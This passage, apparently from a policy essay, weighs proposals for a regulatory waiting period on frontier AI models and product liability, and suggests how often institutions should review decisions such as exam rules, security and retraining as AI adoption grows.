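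David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects from the other side. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs and start-ups can't, and said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. That objection is weaker against the waiting period than against regulation in general, since Parekh says the framework would cover only companies at or near the frontier, though a company trying to join them would still face the costs.

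*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had argued for product liability instead of an approval system. Liability needs no forecast of capabilities, because courts decide after the harm has happened, but for the same reason it cannot help with a harm that no company could pay for. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

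Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race when it asked for a slowdown. The November plan partly addresses this by giving a public agency control over the length of the wait. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. Institutions planning for 2027 cannot yet count on a waiting period.

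### Which decisions can stay annual

Most institutions deal with the effects of AI in use, which may change much more slowly than the best models. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this argument by distinguishing progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, each of which has its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. In fields such as medicine, safety rules and the consequences of mistakes slow adoption further.

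Recent evidence supports much of this. Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than most forecasters expected but still a small share. According to The Next Web's summary, Anthropic accepts in its account of recursive self-improvement that even a very capable AI could not quickly learn a drug's effects over decades, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows.

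However, adoption can be fast when people don't need anyone's permission. A scientist can use a new model to write a third paper this month without waiting for a university to reorganise, and arXiv receives the paper even if it hasn't adopted any AI itself. How fast an institution adopts AI is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will affect it. Planners should look at who has to change before an effect reaches them. An annual cycle is probably fast enough if thousands of employees have to learn a new way of working, but if one outsider with a new model is enough, planners need to consider what the newest models can do.

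| Decision | Suitable cycle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on papers, grant applications or bids | Quarterly, with a trigger | One person with a new model can send far more |
| Computer security and access to systems | Continuous | Attackers can use new models at once |
| Safety tests of frontier models | Each new model, before internal use | Capabilities may change between scheduled reports |
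| Examination rules | Each term | Students can adopt a new model within days |
| Staff training and job descriptions | Annual | People need months to change how they work |
| Forecasts of tax income and employment | Annual | Large effects have not yet appeared |
| Approval of medical treatments | Set by clinical evidence | Long-term effects take years to observe |
| Buildings and degree programmes | Annual review, in stages | Mistakes are expensive to reverse |

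A decision can move from the annual group to the faster one. If the decision depends on adoption, the trigger for moving it should be based on how much people use AI, not on benchmark scores. Todd expects the share of work tasks done with AI's help to reach 12% by 2027. A ministry that plans retraining once a year could use that forecast as its baseline and bring its review forward if the share reached 20%, even if the best models had improved no faster than expected.
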